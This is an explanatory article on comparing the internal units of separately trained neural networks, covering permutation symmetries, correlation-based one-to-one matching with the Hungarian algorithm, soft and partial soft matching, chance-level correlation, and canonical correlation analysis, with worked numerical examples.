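# Aligning Two Separately Trained Neural Networks: One-to-One Unit Matching and Canonical Correlation

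## Two networks, the same inputs and different units

Aligning two neural networks means working out which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. People do this to compare the insides of networks trained separately on the same task. Two such networks may label photographs equally well and hold much the same information internally, but in different units. One-to-one matching pairs each unit of one network with a single unit of the other, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure for assignment problems. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead finds pairs of weighted mixtures of units, one mixture from each network, that correlate as strongly as possible.

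### Layers, units and activation matrices

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and passes every result through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The layer's output is another list of numbers, which goes to the next layer.

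A unit is one coordinate of that output. In a fully connected layer, most people call it a neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and its units are channels, each consisting of one filter's responses across all positions.

To compare layers, researchers feed a fixed set of inputs through a network and record one layer's responses in an activation matrix. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such comparisons, write this matrix as R, with N rows and D columns. What counts as an input depends on the network. For convolutional layers, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, treated each position in each image as a separate sample. In a language model,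 each token (a word or piece of a word) gets its own row.

Both networks receive the same inputs in the same order, so row 5 of each matrix describes the response to the same photograph. The columns, which represent the units, need not match in this way. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) write in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that although the inputs are the same, "there is no direct correspondence between the neurons".

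### Why two training runs differ

Training starts from random weights and improves them in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples drawn in random order. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random initialisation. The four networks had nearly the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%.

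For language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effect of random initial weights from the effect of random data order. With a 300-million-parameter model and five runs per condition, the standard deviation of the loss (the model's prediction error) was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Changing either one alone produced most of the variation seen when both changed.

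Removing both does not make the runs identical. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, retrained an image generator 24 times with the same initial weights, data order and training noise. The runs differed only in rounding, because several graphics processors added up numbers in a varying order. The final weights still differed by about 5–6% of their norm (33% in one run), but the quality score of the generated images barely changed.

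### Reordering the units

Part of the difference between two runs is pure bookkeeping. Take a network A with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = 2h₁ + 3h₂

Network B has the same two hidden units, with the same outgoing weights, in the opposite order. Its unit 1 computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and has outgoing weight 3; its unit 2 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and has outgoing weight 2.

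| Input (x₁, x₂) | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 | Output of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The outputs agree on every input because B adds the same two products in a different order. The outgoing weights have to move with the units. If B kept A's outgoing weights in their old places, the input (3, 1) would give 2·2 + 3·4 = 16.

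*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows in general that reordering the units in a hidden layer doesn't change the layer's contribution to the next one, provided the outgoing weights are reordered to match. Let z be the input to a hidden layer, W the weights into it, W′ the weights out of it, φ the activation function and P a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. Reordering the incoming weights gives φ(PWz), which equals Pφ(Wz) because φ acts on each coordinate separately. Multiplying the outgoing weights by Pᵀ, which undoes the reordering, gives W′PᵀPφ(Wz) = W′φ(Wz), the original result. A hidden layer of d units therefore has d! equivalent orderings, and the counts multiply across layers. The first layer in Li and colleagues' networks had 96 units, which allows about 10¹⁵⁰ orderings.

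*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that, when the initial weights are independent and identically distributed within each layer, a training run is equally likely to end at any reordering of a given solution's units within their layers. Suppose unit 17 in a 96-unit layer detects vertical edges in one run, and a second run learns the same detector. The chance that it is at position 17 again is 1 in 96.

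*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues changes besides reordering that preserve the function of a network with one hidden layer. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten has no effect on the output. Adding a unit whose outgoing weight is zero also has no effect, and neither does splitting a unit into copies. In network A, two copies of h₁, each with outgoing weight 1, have the same effect as one with weight 2. No reordering can line up the enlarged network with the original, because the enlarged one has an extra column. The paper also shows that two networks with spare units can compute exactly the same function even when the similarities between one network's responses to different inputs are nearly uncorrelated with the other's.

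Separate runs can also learn different functions that solve the same task. When Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the toy problem of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on, they got six distinct networks in two families that computed different functions. So two good networks need not contain the same units in any order, and the extent to which they do has to be measured.

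### Correlation between two units

The usual measurement is the Pearson correlation between two columns, one from each activation matrix. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the two units' responses to input i, and ū and v̄ their averages over all the inputs. Then

r(u, v) = Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √[ Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² · Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)² ]

The correlation lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 when one column is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. In the table above, unit 1 of A has a correlation of 0 with unit 1 of B and 1 with unit 2 of B, so the matching units are numbered differently in the two networks.

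Adding a constant to a column doesn't change the correlation, because the column's average shifts by the same amount and subtracting the average cancels the constant. Multiplying a column by a positive number doesn't change it either, because the multiplier appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Soch (2026) gives the proof in *Invariance of the correlation under linear transformation* and notes that a negative multiplier flips the sign.

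Li and colleagues say they chose correlation because it ignores scale. In the ReLU example, a unit with activations 40, 30 and 20 instead of 4, 3 and 2 has the same effect on the next layer if its outgoing weight is a tenth as large. Correlation also ignores a constant offset, which the next layer's bias can absorb. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) notes that flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming and outgoing weights together leaves the network's function unchanged, so a correlation of −1 between tanh units also marks them as equivalent. ReLU units don't have this symmetry.

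Correlation measures only linear relations, but two units could depend on each other nonlinearly. Li and colleagues checked for this by repeating their matching with mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Correlation also depends on the inputs used to compute it, so two units that correlate on photographs of dogs may not correlate on photographs of cars.

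### From strict maps to free ones

Using correlation means choosing to ignore differences in scale and offset. Every alignment method requires a similar choice about which differences between whole layers to ignore. Williams and colleagues make this choice explicit by fixing a set of allowed maps and treating two activation matrices X and Y as equivalent if X = YT for some allowed map T. With real networks, no map gives exact equality, so the task becomes finding the allowed map that brings YT closest to X.

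| Allowed maps | What can happen to a unit | Geometry between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations | It moves, whole, to another position | Keeps distances and angles |
| Rotations and reflections | It spreads over many coordinates | Keeps distances and angles |
| Invertible linear maps | It spreads over many coordinates, with stretching | Keeps neither in general |

One-to-one matching uses only permutations of units. Procrustes alignment finds the best rotation or reflection, and CCA treats two layers as equivalent if any invertible linear map relates them. Every permutation is also a rotation or reflection, and every rotation or reflection is also an invertible linear map. By any single measure of fit, the best map from a less restricted set is therefore at least as good as the best from a more restricted one.

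In a third small network, C, the hidden layer holds (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2 where A holds h₁ and h₂. On the three inputs in the table, no unit of C has a correlation above 0.76 in absolute value with any unit of A, so one-to-one matching finds only a moderate fit, even though a reflection aligns the two layers exactly.

Researchers disagree about how much freedom an alignment should allow. The network's own symmetries support a stricter limit. Zhao and colleagues list which changes each kind of layer tolerates. With no activation function between two layers, any invertible linear map is allowed. When the same function acts on each unit separately, the symmetry that holds in general is reordering the units, and ReLU also allows positive rescaling. The argument for more freedom is that a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo any invertible linear map, so the network as a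 whole would behave as before. Klabunde and colleagues attribute this argument to Raghu and colleagues.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith and colleagues objected that this goes too far. When a layer has more units than there are inputs, all activation matrices of full rank count as equivalent, whatever the networks have learned. The three-input table has nearly the same problem. An invertible linear map plus an offset can carry any triangle in the plane onto any other, so it would fit A perfectly to almost any two-unit layer, related or not. Kornblith and colleagues argued for rotations and reflections instead, which preserve distances between inputs. With Gaussian initial weights, training on rotated activations also gives the same distribution of training trajectories as training on the originals, while a general linear map would change that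 distribution.

Even an alignment method that allows only rotations can be too flexible. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating those axes destroys their meaning. It is a separate question whether single units in ordinary networks form a privileged basis, a set of axes that the network's computation treats differently from other directions.

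### A labelled unit and its counterpart

A free map can fit more than a strict map, but it doesn't keep units intact. It is still unclear how much fit the strict map gives up, and when preserving the identity of single units is worth that loss. Both questions are important in interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network do.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. One unit they describe activates on medical text, such as PubMed abstracts, but not on other text. Suppose a researcher has labelled that unit in one model and wants to find its counterpart in another. A permutation gives her a single candidate. She can check the label against the passages that activate it, then switch the unit off and see how the model's predictions change. CCA may give her a mixture that follows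 medical text more closely, but it may put weight on hundreds of units, in which case the label doesn't apply to any single unit.

If the same mechanisms recur across models, Gurnee and colleagues write, detailed analyses of one model should carry over to the next, perhaps far enough to build a "periodic table" of neural circuits for researchers to consult when they study a new model. If every model arranges its details differently, it makes more sense to build automated methods that work with higher-level representations than to analyse low-level parts by hand. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the search for recurring units to language models of 30 billion parameters, still using Pearson correlation over a common set of inputs.

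## One-to-one matching by correlation

Li and colleagues introduced one-to-one matching by correlation, which pairs the units of two layers so that the sum of the correlations between paired units is as large as possible.

### From activations to a pairing

Take a layer of N units from each network and a set of M inputs.

1. Run the inputs through both networks and record the activation matrices X and Y, each with M rows and N columns.
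2. Standardise every column: subtract its average, then divide by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares). A unit that gives the same response to every input has length zero, so its correlations are undefined. Setting them to zero keeps the next table complete.
3. Compute C = XᵀY. This N × N table is the cross-correlation matrix. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the Pearson correlation between unit i of the first network and unit j of the second.
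4. Choose one entry from each row and each column of C so that the chosen entries have the largest possible sum. Such a choice is a permutation.
5. Reorder the columns of Y so that partners have the same number. The correlations of the pairs now lie along the diagonal of the reordered matrix.

The same pairing also minimises a distance. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) defines the one-to-one matching distance as the smallest value of ‖X − YP‖ over all permutation matrices P, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Two standardised columns with correlation r are a squared distance of 2 − 2r apart, so the permutation that minimises the total squared distance also maximises the total correlation. This depends on the standardisation in step 2. Williams and colleagues define the distance on raw activations, so units with larger activations count for more.

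Suppose two layers of three units have this cross-correlation matrix:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

A greedy procedure repeatedly picks the largest entry whose row and column are both still free. It pairs a₁ with b₁ (0.9) and a₃ with b₃ (0.6), which leaves a₂ with b₂ (0.3), for a total of 1.8. The best permutation keeps a₃ with b₃ but pairs a₁ with b₂ (0.8) and a₂ with b₁ (0.85). The correlation for a₁ falls by 0.1 and the correlation for a₂ rises by 0.55, so the total is 2.25.

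Semi-matching lets units share a partner. Both a₁ and a₂ take b₁, a₃ takes b₃, and b₂ goes unused.

| Procedure | Partner of a₁ | Partner of a₂ | Partner of a₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | 1.80 |
| One-to-one matching | b₂ | b₁ | b₃ | 2.25 |
| Semi-matching | b₁ | b₁ | b₃ | 2.35 |

Semi-matching never has a lower total than one-to-one matching, because it uses the largest entry in every row. But its total depends on which network's units are matched to the other's. If each unit of the second network is matched to its most correlated unit in the first, b₁ and b₂ are both matched to a₁, and the total is 2.3.

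The matching with the highest total correlation can give a particular unit a weakly correlated partner even when a better one exists. In the example, a₁ and b₁ are each other's most correlated partners, but one-to-one matching separates them because a₂ has no other good partner. A researcher who has labelled a₁ and wants its counterpart should check a₁'s whole row of the cross-correlation matrix as well as its assigned partner.

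### Solving the assignment problem

Three units have only six permutations, so checking them all is easy, but checking every permutation of 96 units is impossible. Step 4 is an assignment problem, which can be solved exactly without this search.

The search is unnecessary because allowing fractional pairings doesn't improve the best score. Suppose a unit can be split between partners, so that a₁ could be half paired with b₁ and half with b₂. Let Pᵢⱼ be the weight on the pair i, j. The weights are nonnegative and every row and column of P sums to 1, which makes P a doubly stochastic matrix. The score ΣPᵢⱼCᵢⱼ and the constraints are all linear in the weights, so finding the best P is a linear program, which general solvers can handle efficiently.

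By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so no doubly stochastic matrix scores higher than the best permutation. In the example, splitting a₁ and a₂ evenly between b₁ and b₂ gives (1.8 + 2.25)/2 = 2.025, which is less than 2.25. Khosla and Williams use this argument to show that the matching distance is easy to compute.

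Harold Kuhn published the Hungarian algorithm in 1955, building on work by the Hungarian mathematicians Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry. The algorithm keeps a number, or price, for every row and every column. The price of row i plus the price of column j must never be less than Cᵢⱼ. Since a permutation uses each row and each column once, its total can't exceed the sum of all the prices, and a permutation that reaches this sum must be optimal. On the example, the algorithm runs as follows:

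1. Set each row's price to its largest entry (0.9, 0.85 and 0.6) and each column's price to 0. The prices sum to 2.35, the semi-matching total.
2. Allow a pair only if its two prices add up to exactly its correlation. This allows a₁–b₁, a₂–b₁ and a₃–b₃. Pair a₁ with b₁ and a₃ with b₃. Nothing is left for a₂, because b₁ already has a partner.
3. Lower the prices of a₁ and a₂ and raise the price of b₁, all by the same amount, until a new pair becomes allowed. At 0.1 the pair a₁–b₂ does. The prices now sum to 2.25.
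4. Move a₁ to b₂ and pair a₂ with b₁. Every unit has a partner, and the total is 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.6 = 2.25, the sum of the prices. No permutation can do better.

Each round adds one pair and takes about N² operations in a good implementation, so the full matching takes about N³. The Jonker–Volgenant algorithm, which Williams and colleagues use, also takes about N³ operations. In each round, it searches for the shortest path from an unpaired row to a free column. For a layer of 4,096 units, N³ is about 7 × 10¹⁰, which is manageable on an ordinary computer. Computing the cross-correlation matrix takes about MN² operations, so it takes more operations than the matching when there are many more inputs than units.

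Li and colleagues name a different method, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which on its own maximises the number of pairs and ignores their weights. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, use Li and colleagues' objective with the Hungarian algorithm. They also point out that several layers in a residual network add their outputs to one running total, so reordering the network's units without changing its function requires applying the same permutation to all of those layers.

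### What a high correlation means

One-to-one matching treats correlation as a measure of similarity between units. Li and colleagues' check with mutual information supports this for their networks, but two units can correlate because they respond to different things that occur together. On a set of farm photographs, a unit that detects cows would correlate with one that detects grass. Adding photographs of cows in barns and of empty lawns would weaken that correlation.

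The sum in step 4 uses signed correlations, so a correlation of −0.9 counts as worse than 0. Taking absolute values makes −0.9 as good as 0.9. Absolute values suit tanh units, which have a sign-flip symmetry, and signed correlations suit ReLU units, which don't. Absolute values also complicate labels. If a unit responds to medical text, a partner with a correlation of −0.9 responds to nearly everything else, so it carries almost the same information but needs the opposite label.

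### Layers of different widths

Strict one-to-one matching uses a permutation matrix, which is square, so the two layers must have equal width. Semi-matching and rectangular matching work for any widths. Rectangular matching gives each unit in the narrower layer its own partner and leaves the surplus units in the wider layer unmatched.

Khosla and Williams object that under both methods a wide layer tends to look similar to everything. In their example, networks X and Y have three units each, and no unit of X has any similarity to a unit of Y. A third network, Z, has six units, three matching those in X and three matching those in Y. Semi-matching gives X and Y a score of 0, but gives both X and Z and Y and Z a score of 1. Someone who saw only the two perfect scores would expect X and Y to be alike. Rectangular matching gives the same three scores.

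Their alternative, soft matching, comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material between places at the lowest cost. Let the layers have N₁ and N₂ units. Each unit of the first layer is a warehouse that holds 1/N₁ of the material, and each unit of the second is a warehouse that needs 1/N₂ of it. Pᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from i to j, under these constraints:

Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ = 1/N₁ for every i, Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ = 1/N₂ for every j

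The soft-matching score is the largest value of ΣPᵢⱼCᵢⱼ that the constraints allow. When the layers are equally wide, P is a doubly stochastic matrix divided by N. The best plan is again a permutation, so the score is the average correlation of the one-to-one pairs, 2.25/3 = 0.75 in the three-unit example. When the widths differ, some units have to split their weight across several units in the other layer.

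In the three-network example, a unit of X holds 1/3 of the material, but its match in Z can take only 1/6. The other half of the unit's material has to go to units of Z that match Y, where the similarity is 0. The score for X and Z is therefore 0.5, as is the score for Y and Z. Soft matching gives the same score in both directions, while semi-matching gives 1 from X to Z and 0.5 from Z to X. The corresponding soft-matching distance obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. The network simplex algorithm finds the best plan in about N³ log N operations.

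Soft matching also has a weakness, because it gives every unit in a layer the same weight. Suppose we add a second copy of h₁ to the earlier network A, which has units h₁ and h₂, without changing the function it computes. Every unit in either network has a perfect counterpart in the other, so semi-matching gives 1 in both directions. But h₁ has half the total weight in A, while its two copies together have two thirds in the enlarged network. Soft matching therefore has to match a sixth of the total weight between h₂ and a copy of h₁. On the three inputs used earlier, h₁ and h₂ have a correlation of 0, so the soft-matching score is 5/6.

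How to score the plan is a separate choice. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses the plan to blend each unit's partners into a single column, then correlates the unit with that blend. When the networks have different widths, a unit can score well against a blend without resembling any single unit in it. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) applies the same idea to whole networks by finding a plan between layers as well as plans between units, so it can compare networks of different depths.

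### Units without a counterpart

Equal widths don't guarantee that every unit has a counterpart. Li and colleagues noticed that where semi-matching and one-to-one matching choose different partners, the one-to-one partner is often much worse. They suggest that the two networks may devote different numbers of units to the same thing. If one network has six filters for faces and the other has five, five pairs may be good, but the sixth filter has to be matched with an almost unrelated one.

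The simplest remedy is to apply a threshold after matching, discarding every pair whose correlation is below some cutoff. This removes the bad pairs but doesn't undo their effect on the others. In the three-unit example, a cutoff of 0.84 keeps only a₂–b₁ (0.85). The most similar pair in the matrix, a₁–b₁ (0.9), is missing because the matching had already separated it to find a partner for a₂.

In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) tested this kind of filtering on two ResNet-18 image classifiers with different random initialisations. They used as a reference a slow procedure that repeatedly removes the unit whose removal most improves the alignment, then redoes the matching. Ranking units by their correlations under a single soft matching did far worse, because it removed units that the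 alignment needed.

Their own method, partial soft matching, leaves some units unmatched from the start. It turns the equalities of soft matching into upper limits and fixes the total:

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/N₁, Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/N₂, Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ = s

The number s, between 0 and 1, is the share of the material that has to move. With s = 1/3, the three-unit example pairs only a₁ with b₁. In the ResNet-18 test, partial soft matching selected units almost as well as the slow procedure and required one optimisation for each value of s.

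In a simulation, Kapoor and colleagues compared a reference population of 100 units with two candidates. One candidate had counterparts for all 100 units plus 60 units of noise. The other had 100 units, 80 of which had counterparts in the reference. Ordinary soft matching scored the second candidate higher, 0.415 to 0.339, because it had to match the first candidate's noise units too. Partial soft matching scored the first higher, 0.715 to 0.645. The simulated noise was unrelated to any other unit, so it was easier to exclude than a real unit that partly resembles several others.

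The user has to choose s. Kapoor and colleagues compute the cost of the best plan for a range of values and look for an elbow in the curve, where matching more units starts to raise the cost sharply. A smooth curve has no real elbow, and the procedure then tends to pick a value at one end of the range. Reports of the score should also include the matched share, because dropping units can easily raise the average. When Kapoor and colleagues matched brain-scan measurements between two people, the share of matches that fell in the right brain area rose from 0.833 to 0.971 for one pair of areas, but only 42% of the measurements contributed. Partial soft matching also no longer satisfies the triangle inequality.

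*PLOT* (2026) relaxes similar constraints to match the variables of an abstract causal model to places inside a single network. Some candidate places have nothing to do with the variables, so a plan that has to use all of them is too rigid.

### How much correlation chance produces

Matching finds the best available partners even when two networks have nothing in common, so the average correlation of the pairs comes out above zero. Across M independent inputs, the measured correlation between two unrelated units varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√M. A unit with N possible partners gets the largest of N such values. The largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution is about √(2 ln N), so the best unrelated partner has a correlation of roughly

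√(2 ln N / M)

| Units in the other layer (N) | M = 100 | M = 1,000 | M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 512 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The correlation that unrelated units reach by chance depends much more on the number of inputs than on the number of units. Jordan and colleagues report a typical correlation of about 0.4 for aligned pairs. With 4,096 units and 100 inputs, unrelated units would reach that level by chance. With 10,000 inputs, 0.4 would be about ten times the chance level.

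*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) derives the distribution of the largest absolute correlation. When the N candidates are uncorrelated with one another, the square of this correlation is about (2 ln N − ln ln N)/M, where M is the number of inputs. The ln ln N term lowers the estimated correlation for 512 units and 100 inputs from 0.35 to 0.33.

In wide layers, requiring one-to-one matches hardly changes the correlation expected by chance. Lifshits and Tadevosian (2021), in *Gaussian Assignment Process*, consider an N × N table of independent normal draws. They prove that the average entry in the best permutation approaches √(2 ln N) as N grows, the same leading term as when every row takes its largest entry and columns can be shared. A greedy rule, in which each row in turn takes its largest entry among the unused columns, also gives this leading term.

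The formula can fail badly for units that rarely respond. Fan and colleagues warn that the largest chance correlation is sensitive to heavy-tailed data, in which a few extreme values dominate. Suppose a unit responds to exactly one of 10,000 inputs, and each of 4,096 unrelated units also responds to exactly one, picked at random. There is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them responds to the same input as the first unit, which gives a correlation of 1, whereas the formula puts the largest chance correlation at 0.04. The formula is also less reliable when inputs depend on each other. Neighbouring positions in an image look alike, so a million positions provide less evidence than a million separate images.

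A safer approach is to measure the chance level on the activations themselves. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a way to do this for any similarity score. The method shuffles the rows of one activation matrix, so that one network's response to input 5 lines up with the other's response to, say, input 812. It then recomputes the score and repeats the process many times. At the 5% level, a real score is above chance if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled scores. For one-to-one matching, every shuffle needs its own search for the best pairing, because otherwise only the real score benefits from picking the best partners.

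Shuffling keeps each unit's activations, so rare responses stay rare, and it keeps the correlations within each layer. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is false for neighbouring tokens or image positions. Shuffling whole images, while keeping the positions within each image in their original order, avoids that problem.

Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reporting the best result adds another selection. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by using the same shuffle for all layers and applying the same selection to the shuffled scores.

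Another safeguard is to choose partners on one set of inputs and measure their correlations on another, as *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) does with semi-matching. The correlations between partners that matched only by chance then average about zero on the new inputs.

A score above these chance levels is still weak evidence that single units correspond. Many units might correlate across networks only because they respond slightly to something general, such as an image's brightness. For a stricter comparison, Khosla and Williams randomly rotate one network's activations, which preserves the information in the layer but mixes its units, and then recompute the soft-matching score. If the score falls, the original units align better with the other network's units than random mixtures of them do.

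## Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works with weighted mixtures of units rather than matching individual units one to one. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024), in *Canonical Correlation Analysis*, trace the idea to Jordan in 1875 and Hotelling in 1936. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, brought it to the comparison of deep networks.

### Finding the mixtures

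Let X and Y be the activation matrices of a layer in network A and a layer in network B on the same M inputs, with the average of every column subtracted. A mixture of A's units is a column Xα, where α is a list of weights, one per unit. A mixture of B's units is Yβ. The calculation needs only three matrices:

F = XᵀX / M, G = YᵀY / M, D = XᵀY / M

F holds the variances and covariances of A's units, and G holds those of B's units. D, the cross-covariance matrix, holds the covariances between A's units and B's. The correlation between the two mixtures is

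r(Xα, Yβ) = αᵀDβ / √(αᵀFα · βᵀGβ)

CCA chooses α and β to maximize the correlation between the two mixtures. It then finds another pair of mixtures, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats until the narrower layer has no directions left. The mixtures are called the canonical directions, and the correlations within each pair are the canonical correlations.

The denominator complicates the search, because units in the same layer correlate with one another. Whitening removes this complication. Let R be the symmetric matrix for which RFR is the identity matrix, and let S do the same for G. The columns of XR are then uncorrelated with one another and have variance one, and so are the columns of YS. Writing α = Rp and β = Sq turns αᵀFα into pᵀp and βᵀGβ into qᵀq. If p and q have length 1, the denominator is 1 and the correlation is simply

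pᵀKq, where K = RDS

K is the cross-covariance matrix of the whitened layers. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, finish the derivation with a singular value decomposition, which writes K as UΛVᵀ. U and V are rotations, possibly with a reflection, and Λ has the numbers ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the rotated coordinates p′ = Uᵀp and q′ = Vᵀq, the correlation is

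ρ₁p′₁q′₁ + ρ₂p′₂q′₂ + …

Since p′ and q′ still have length 1, this sum is at most ρ₁, which it reaches when both lists are (1, 0, 0, …). The highest possible correlation is therefore ρ₁, and the weights that achieve it are the first columns of RU and SV. A mixture uncorrelated with this one must have a zero in the first rotated coordinate, so the highest correlation for the next pair is ρ₂. The same argument applies to each later pair, so one decomposition gives them all.

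Procrustes alignment also uses a singular value decomposition, but it decomposes the cross-covariance matrix of the layers without whitening them first. So CCA is Procrustes alignment applied to whitened layers.

### A two-unit example

Suppose two layers of two units respond to four inputs as follows.

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
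| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every column has an average of 3. After subtracting it, a₁ becomes (3, 1, −1, −3), which has variance (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The other entries of F, G and D are calculated the same way. In each matrix, the two diagonal entries are equal and so are the two off-diagonal entries. Each matrix therefore multiplies the sum direction (1, 1) by the diagonal entry plus the off-diagonal entry, and the difference direction (1, −1) by the diagonal entry minus the off-diagonal entry.

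| Matrix | Diagonal entry | Off-diagonal entry | Factor for the sum | Factor for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (within A) | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| G (within B) | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| D (between A and B) | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 | 3 |

Whitening divides each factor of D by the square roots of the corresponding factors of F and G, so the canonical correlations are 10/√(8 × 12.5) = 1 for the sums and 3/√(2 × 12.5) = 0.6 for the differences. The perfect correlation is visible in the raw table, where a₁ + a₂ is (10, 10, 2, 2) and b₁ + b₂ is (11, 11, 1, 1).

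One-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, each with a correlation of 6.5/√(5 × 12.5) = 0.82. The average canonical correlation is slightly lower, at 0.8, even though CCA has more freedom. This is because the canonical directions within a layer must be uncorrelated, so the shared sum counts only once, while in one-to-one matching it raises the correlation of both pairs.

### The shared space

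Multiplying X by RU and Y by SV puts both networks into a shared space, with one coordinate per canonical direction. In the example, with averages already subtracted, A's coordinates are (a₁ + a₂)/4 and (a₁ − a₂)/2, and B's are (b₁ + b₂)/5 and (b₁ − b₂)/5. The divisors give every coordinate a variance of one. On input 1, A is at (1, 1) and B is at (1, 1.4). On input 3, A is at (−1, 1) and B is at (−1, −0.2). The first coordinates always match, but the second match only loosely.

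When the layers have equal width, RU has an inverse, which leads from the shared space back to A's units. Going from B into the shared space and then out to A gives a map from B's units to A's:

Y → Y · SV · (RU)⁻¹

In the example, this map predicts a₁ as 0.6b₁ + 0.2b₂ and a₂ as 0.2b₁ + 0.6b₂. For input 1, adding the averages back gives predictions of 6.4 and 3.6, and the true values are 6 and 4. Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues use this map in *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) to align two networks before averaging their weights.

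The map preserves the variance of each shared coordinate, but linear regression would give the most accurate linear prediction of A's activations. It would first multiply each of B's shared coordinates by its canonical correlation, which in the example lowers the average squared error in the second coordinate from 0.8 to 0.64.

### What CCA ignores

CCA depends only on the linear span of each layer's units, which is the set of all columns that linear combinations of them can produce. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* therefore classifies CCA as a measure of how well two linear subspaces align. Replacing a₂ with a₁ + a₂ leaves the span unchanged, because subtracting a₁ recovers a₂, so the canonical correlations stay the same. The correlations between individual units do change, and the best one-to-one matching can change as well.

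CCA also weights every whitened direction equally. In the example, the sum carries 80% of the variance in A and the difference 20%, but each contributes one canonical correlation to the average. In a real layer, a direction with a thousandth of the variance can count as much as the largest one. Kornblith and colleagues object in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that variance is informative, because networks with different random initialisations develop similar high-variance directions. CCA gives two networks the same score whether they agree only in their high-variance directions or only in their low-variance ones.

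Raghu and colleagues give an example of how canonical correlations can mislead. Layer P has 50 dimensions. Layers Q and T each have 200, of which 50 align perfectly with P. The other 150 are noise in Q but useful in T. P has the same canonical correlations with Q as with T, all 50 equal to 1, although it captures everything important in Q and misses most of T.

### What happens to single units

A canonical direction usually puts weight on many units. Raghu and colleagues measured this in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, using a variant of CCA described below. They found that projecting the output of a 512-unit layer onto the top 25 directions kept nearly all of the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell when they restricted the top 20 directions to the 100 units that contributed most, so those directions must draw on at least five units each, on average.

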